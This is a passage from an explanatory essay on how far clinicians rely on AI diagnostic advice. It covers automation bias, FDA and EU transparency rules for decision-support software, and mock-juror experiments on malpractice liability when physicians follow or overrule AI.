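By this reasoning, simple trust is justified if a program has proved more accurate than its users on similar patients and their only way to check its advice is to look at the same image again. It is easier to justify when a mistake would do little harm or would be caught before it did any. Time pressure alone doesn't justify it, since a hurried physician can still check the few pieces of advice that could cause serious harm.

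A quick check against independent evidence is worth making even when the program is very good. Looking up a potassium level before stopping a patient's tablets takes a physician about 15 seconds. If the program makes five errors in 100 cases, and the check catches four of them without overturning any correct advice, each error avoided takes about six minutes of checking. If the program is right 99 percent of the time and the check catches the same share of errors, each one takes about half an hour, which is still worthwhile if the error could stop a patient's heart.

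The critics' argument also depends on the program continuing to work. On the last ten heart sounds, the AI was always wrong, but participants got 58 percent right. Their involvement lowered accuracy by about 9 points while the AI worked well and raised it by 58 points when the AI failed completely. On those figures, keeping them involved would improve overall accuracy only if the AI failed completely in more than about one case in eight. But participants were poor at noticing the failure. Only 6 of the 48 said without prompting that the AI had become less reliable, and 18 said so when asked directly about changes.

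Schlicker and colleagues therefore propose that hospitals and developers share the monitoring, using tools that track the system's performance across many patients. One way is to check a random sample of cases thoroughly. A program that is right 95 percent of the time should make about 10 mistakes in 200 cases. If its accuracy fell to 85 percent, it would make about 30. A hospital checking the sample would almost certainly notice the increase, even though each physician might have seen only one or two of the mistakes.

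## Do transparency rules ensure that clinicians check?

Transparency rules do not ensure that clinicians check AI advice, which is the behavior that measures of reliance track. The American and European rules concern whether clinicians are able to check. A company can pass the American test without evidence that any clinician has checked its software's advice. The threat of a lawsuit gives clinicians a separate reason to check, but it may also push them to go along with an AI's warnings.

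### The American test

In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices, which can include software. Under a 2016 law, the 21st Century Cures Act, clinical decision support is not a device if it meets four conditions:

1. It does not acquire, process or analyse medical images, signals from laboratory instruments, or patterns such as a heart tracing.
2. It displays, analyses or prints medical information, such as a patient's test results or a clinical guideline.
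3. It supports or gives recommendations to a health professional, not a patient.
4. Its maker intends the professional to be able to "independently review the basis" for the recommendations, so that she does not rely primarily on them.

The FDA explains how it reads these conditions in *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), a non-binding guidance document. The current version, dated January 29, 2026, replaced one issued about three weeks earlier.

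The FDA recommends that makers meet the fourth condition by describing in plain language what the software is for, what data it uses, how they developed the algorithm and how it performed in clinical studies. It also recommends that the software point out gaps in the patient's data. The study results are more useful than a box on an image because they measure reliability, which Ferrario and Loi object that explanations don't do.

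The fourth condition in effect replaces the FDA's review with the clinician's. Software that meets the conditions can reach hospitals without the agency examining it as a device. If clinicians then accept its advice unchecked, perhaps nobody independent of the maker has checked it.

### Images and urgent decisions

A real version of the program in the chest X-ray experiment would fail the first condition because it analyses an image. The FDA lists software that detects and highlights abnormalities in images among its examples of devices. Such software stays under FDA oversight no matter how good its explanations are, and that oversight can include clearance or approval before sale. Software that works only from a radiologist's written report can still qualify for the exemption, because the report counts as medical information.

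The guidance also covers automation bias, which can lead clinicians to follow incorrect advice or miss something because no prompt appeared. According to the FDA, the bias increases when a decision is urgent, because the user has too little time to consider other information. Software for critical, time-sensitive decisions therefore fails the fourth condition. The FDA doesn't intend to regulate a program that predicts a patient's future risk of cardiovascular events from facts such as smoking and blood pressure, but it would regulate one that predicts an event in the next 24 hours.

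Until January 2026, the FDA considered urgency under the third condition instead, according to Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026). The law firm also notes that the FDA still hasn't defined "time-critical".

The FDA is right that a clinician with no time can't check, but having time doesn't mean she will. Physicians in the chest X-ray experiment had no time limit, and wrong advice still misled most of them.

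Some urgent advice is easy to check. A high potassium level may need action within hours, so the FDA might well treat a program that recommends stopping a patient's potassium tablets as a device, even though a physician can look up the reading in seconds. A program whose recommendation rests on three long clinical trials can fall outside the device rules if the decision isn't urgent, even though hardly anyone would read the trials before prescribing.

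### Taking one product through the test

One of the FDA's examples is a program that gives clinicians a ranked list of treatments for depression. It compares the patient's diagnosis and demographics with the results in a database of clinical studies.

The program meets the first condition because it uses no images or signals, and the second because medical records and clinical studies are medical information. It meets the third because it offers a professional a list of options. A single specific recommendation would normally fail this condition, though the FDA doesn't intend to enforce the rules if only one option is clinically appropriate. Spitzer and colleagues' experiment with radiologists suggests that lists aren't necessarily safer.

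The program fails the fourth condition, so it is a device. It doesn't provide the full reports of the studies, identify the studies that best match the patient, or show the warnings from the drugs' labels. A very similar program that ranks chemotherapy drugs meets the condition because it does all three.

The maker of the depression program could presumably pass too by adding the missing material. It would not have to show that psychiatrists read any of it. The FDA only expects the intended users to have "sufficient time and training" to assess the studies. The guidance comes closest to requiring evidence about users where it says that developers "may need to perform usability testing" in some cases. Such a test could show that psychiatrists can find and understand the studies, but not that they will look for them when they are busy.

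Suppose the maker's logs later showed that psychiatrists opened a study for 2 of every 100 recommendations they accepted. The guidance does not make the exemption depend on that figure.

This approach is defensible because a regulator can inspect what a program displays before it goes on sale, but not how clinicians will behave in hundreds of hospitals with different workloads. Clinicians also can't check advice if they have nothing to check it against. But before the sale, a maker could also mix a few wrong recommendations into a realistic series of cases and record how often clinicians reject them. Counting how often clinicians open the sources would be easier, but if the exemption depended on clicks, makers could force clinicians to click. The physicians tested by Chanda and colleagues had to assess every source and still gave up right answers.

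### The European rules

In the United States, software can be exempt from device regulation if its advice can be checked, whereas EU regulation requires advice to be checkable. According to DLA Piper's *Digital Omnibus and AI Act updates*, most medical devices that contain AI count as "high-risk" under the EU's AI Act and must meet requirements on transparency and human oversight. These requirements can cover software that reads X-rays, which the American exemption excludes.

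Article 14 of the Act requires makers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Those overseeing a system must be able to understand its abilities and limits, interpret its output correctly, and disregard or override that output. Makers must also provide the system in a way that enables users to stay aware that they may over-rely on it, a tendency the article calls automation bias. Under Article 26, hospitals must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

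None of this applies to medical devices yet. The Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments, postponed the requirements for high-risk systems, and Kennedys' *The 2025 European Commission EU digital omnibus package* lists human oversight among those affected. The new date for AI in medical devices is August 2, 2028, according to COBALT's *Digital Omnibus on AI*. For certain other uses, such as recruitment and credit scoring, it is December 2, 2027. COBALT attributes the delay to unfinished technical standards and official guidelines.

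Unlike the American test, Article 14 treats over-reliance as a risk even when nobody is in a hurry. But the awareness it calls for is a weak remedy, since planted errors misled the physicians in Qazi and colleagues' trial despite their AI training. Emma, the hypothetical physician who accepts every answer, could still do so with a program that satisfies both the American and the European rules.

### How mock jurors treat disagreement

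Clinicians also have to think about lawsuits. In November 2026, *Doctors who disagree with AI could face legal jeopardy* (Bettelheim, 2026) reported that physicians who overrule an AI may be more likely to lose a malpractice case. The main research behind this report is an experiment by Michael Bernstein and colleagues, published in *NEJM AI* in June 2025.

Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) describes a study in which more than 1,300 members of the public acted as jurors in two invented cases. A radiologist missed a brain bleed in one case and a lung cancer in the other. The researchers varied whether an AI was involved and whether it had found the problem.

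In the brain case, 56 percent of jurors sided with the patient when there was no AI, and 73 percent did when the AI had found the bleeding. In the lung case, the figures were about 65 percent with no AI and about 79 percent when the AI had found the cancer.

Agreeing with the AI didn't clearly protect the radiologist. *Juror perception of radiologist liability can be affected by artificial intelligence* (2 Minute Medicine, 2025) reports that when the AI also missed the bleeding, 50 percent of jurors sided with the patient, which was not significantly different from the result without AI (P = 0.33). The share siding with the patient fell to 34 percent when jurors also learned how often the AI's "normal" results are wrong. Bernstein suggests that people otherwise tend to assume AI gets everything right.

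The headline "doctors who disagree with AI" is too broad, because whenever the AI and the radiologist disagreed in this experiment, the AI was right. Jurors were judging someone who had rejected correct advice. A radiologist who correctly dismisses a false alarm has usually harmed nobody, so there is nothing to sue over. But when she dismisses an alarm, she can't be sure it is false. She can protect herself by ordering another scan, which is the kind of defensive medicine Bernstein worries about. She therefore has an incentive to act on the AI's alarms, whether or not she has examined them properly, but no similar incentive to accept its all-clears.

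### When the advice is unusual

An older line of research varied the advice itself. In *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*, Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021) asked US adults about a woman with ovarian cancer. An AI recommended either the standard dose of a chemotherapy drug or five times that dose, and her physician either followed the recommendation or gave the other dose. The treatment harmed her in every version. Participants rated from 1 to 7 whether a reasonable physician could have made the same decision.

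In *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment in the United States and extended it to Germany, where courts rely heavily on medical experts they appoint. The table shows average ratings, where higher ratings mean less risk of liability.

| Raters | Standard advice accepted | Standard advice rejected | Unusual advice accepted | Unusual advice rejected |
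|---|---|---|---|---|
| **US public, 2020** | 5.77 | 3.87 | 5.09 | 4.55 |
| **US public, 2023** | 5.45 | 4.74 | 5.16 | 5.03 |
| **German public, 2023** | 5.24 | 4.73 | 4.80 | 4.94 |
| **German physicians, 2023–24** | 6.03 | 5.31 | 6.07 | 5.79 |

(The published figure for German physicians and accepted unusual advice is 60.07, evidently a misprint for 6.07.)

All four groups thought it less reasonable to reject standard advice than to accept it. This difference is partly due to the treatment, because a physician who rejects standard advice also gives an unusual dose. Comparing physicians who gave the same dose with and without the AI's support is more informative. Among the US public, that support raised reasonableness ratings by 1.22 points in 2020 and 0.42 points in 2023, whichever dose the physician gave. The two surveys recruited people through different companies, so the drop doesn't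 prove that Americans have become less impressed by AI.

Contrary to the November headline, physicians in the newer surveys who rejected unusual advice were rated about as well as those who accepted it. Tacconelli and colleagues call the ratings statistically equivalent, but their test allowed for a medium-sized difference. German physicians' ratings are compatible with a penalty of up to 0.67 points for rejecting unusual advice, nearly as large as the 0.72-point penalty they gave for rejecting standard advice.

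The public in both countries rated the physician's decision to accept standard advice the most reasonable of the four, although the advice was wrong and following it harmed the patient. Participants did not learn whether the physician had checked anything.

### When jurors can see the check

A second experiment by Bernstein's group did vary the checking. According to Penn State's *How AI integrated clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception*, 282 mock jurors read about a radiologist who missed bleeding in the brain that an AI had flagged. In one version, the radiologist read the scan once, after the AI had flagged it. In the other, the radiologist read it before seeing the AI's result and again afterwards. Nearly 75 percent of jurors thought the radiologist who read the scan once had failed in the duty of care, compared with 53 percent for the radiologist who read it twice.

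This gives physicians a reason to check, and to form their own view first. But the second reading did not help the patient, because the radiologist made the same mistake both times. Jurors rewarded a visible effort to check, but clinical experiments on forming a view first have had mixed results. AJMC's *AI Double Reads May Reduce Radiologist Malpractice Liability* (2026) notes that it is unknown whether two readings would protect a radiologist from liability when the AI misses the problem too.

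Physicians also see a legal risk in over-reliance. All ten physicians interviewed for *Understanding the Impact of Physicians' Legal Considerations on XAI Systems* (2025) worried about colleagues accepting AI diagnoses without thinking critically, which could count as negligence. One also worried that recording whether physicians accepted or rejected the AI's advice could affect their liability. If hospitals measure reliance by logging whether physicians check the advice, those logs could later be used as evidence against the physicians.

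All of this evidence comes from invented cases or interviews. Real jurors hear competing experts, many cases settle before trial, and few precedents exist. *AMA lays out who should be liable when clinical AI harms patients* (Bruce, 2026) reports that the American Medical Association published a framework in October 2026 that divides responsibility among physicians, developers and health systems. In November the association called for laws to shield clinicians from liability when AI products harm patients. A broad shield would make it legally safer for clinicians to overrule an AI, but it could also weaken their legal reason to check its advice.

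### Transparency after something goes wrong

Transparency can be worth requiring even if it never helps a clinician catch an error at the bedside. *Governing Artificial Intelligence in Radiology*, a systematic review, reports that *black-box* systems, whose workings people can't inspect, make it hard to establish what caused a clinical error and who was responsible.

Suppose the man with the cough had a tumour, and his physician accepted the program's diagnosis of pneumonia. To find out a year later why he went untreated, investigators would need to know which version of the program read his X-ray, what it displayed, how often it mistakes tumours for pneumonia, and whether his film from the year before was available. They could then work out whether the fault lay with the maker, the hospital or the physician, and look for other patients with the same problem. They could do all this whether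 or not the physician read an explanation before she accepted the diagnosis.

Without such records, people may blame whoever is easiest to hold responsible. In *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (2026), an experiment with 199 mock jurors, a third of participants put some of the blame for harm on an AI system. When they learned that the system could not legally bear fault, they often shifted that blame to its user or the victim. If jurors treat medical cases the same way, a physician could be held responsible for a program's mistakes as well as her own.

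Accountability requires different information from a quick bedside check. An explanation that doesn't accurately describe how the program works can still give a physician something to test, but it could lead investigators to the wrong cause.
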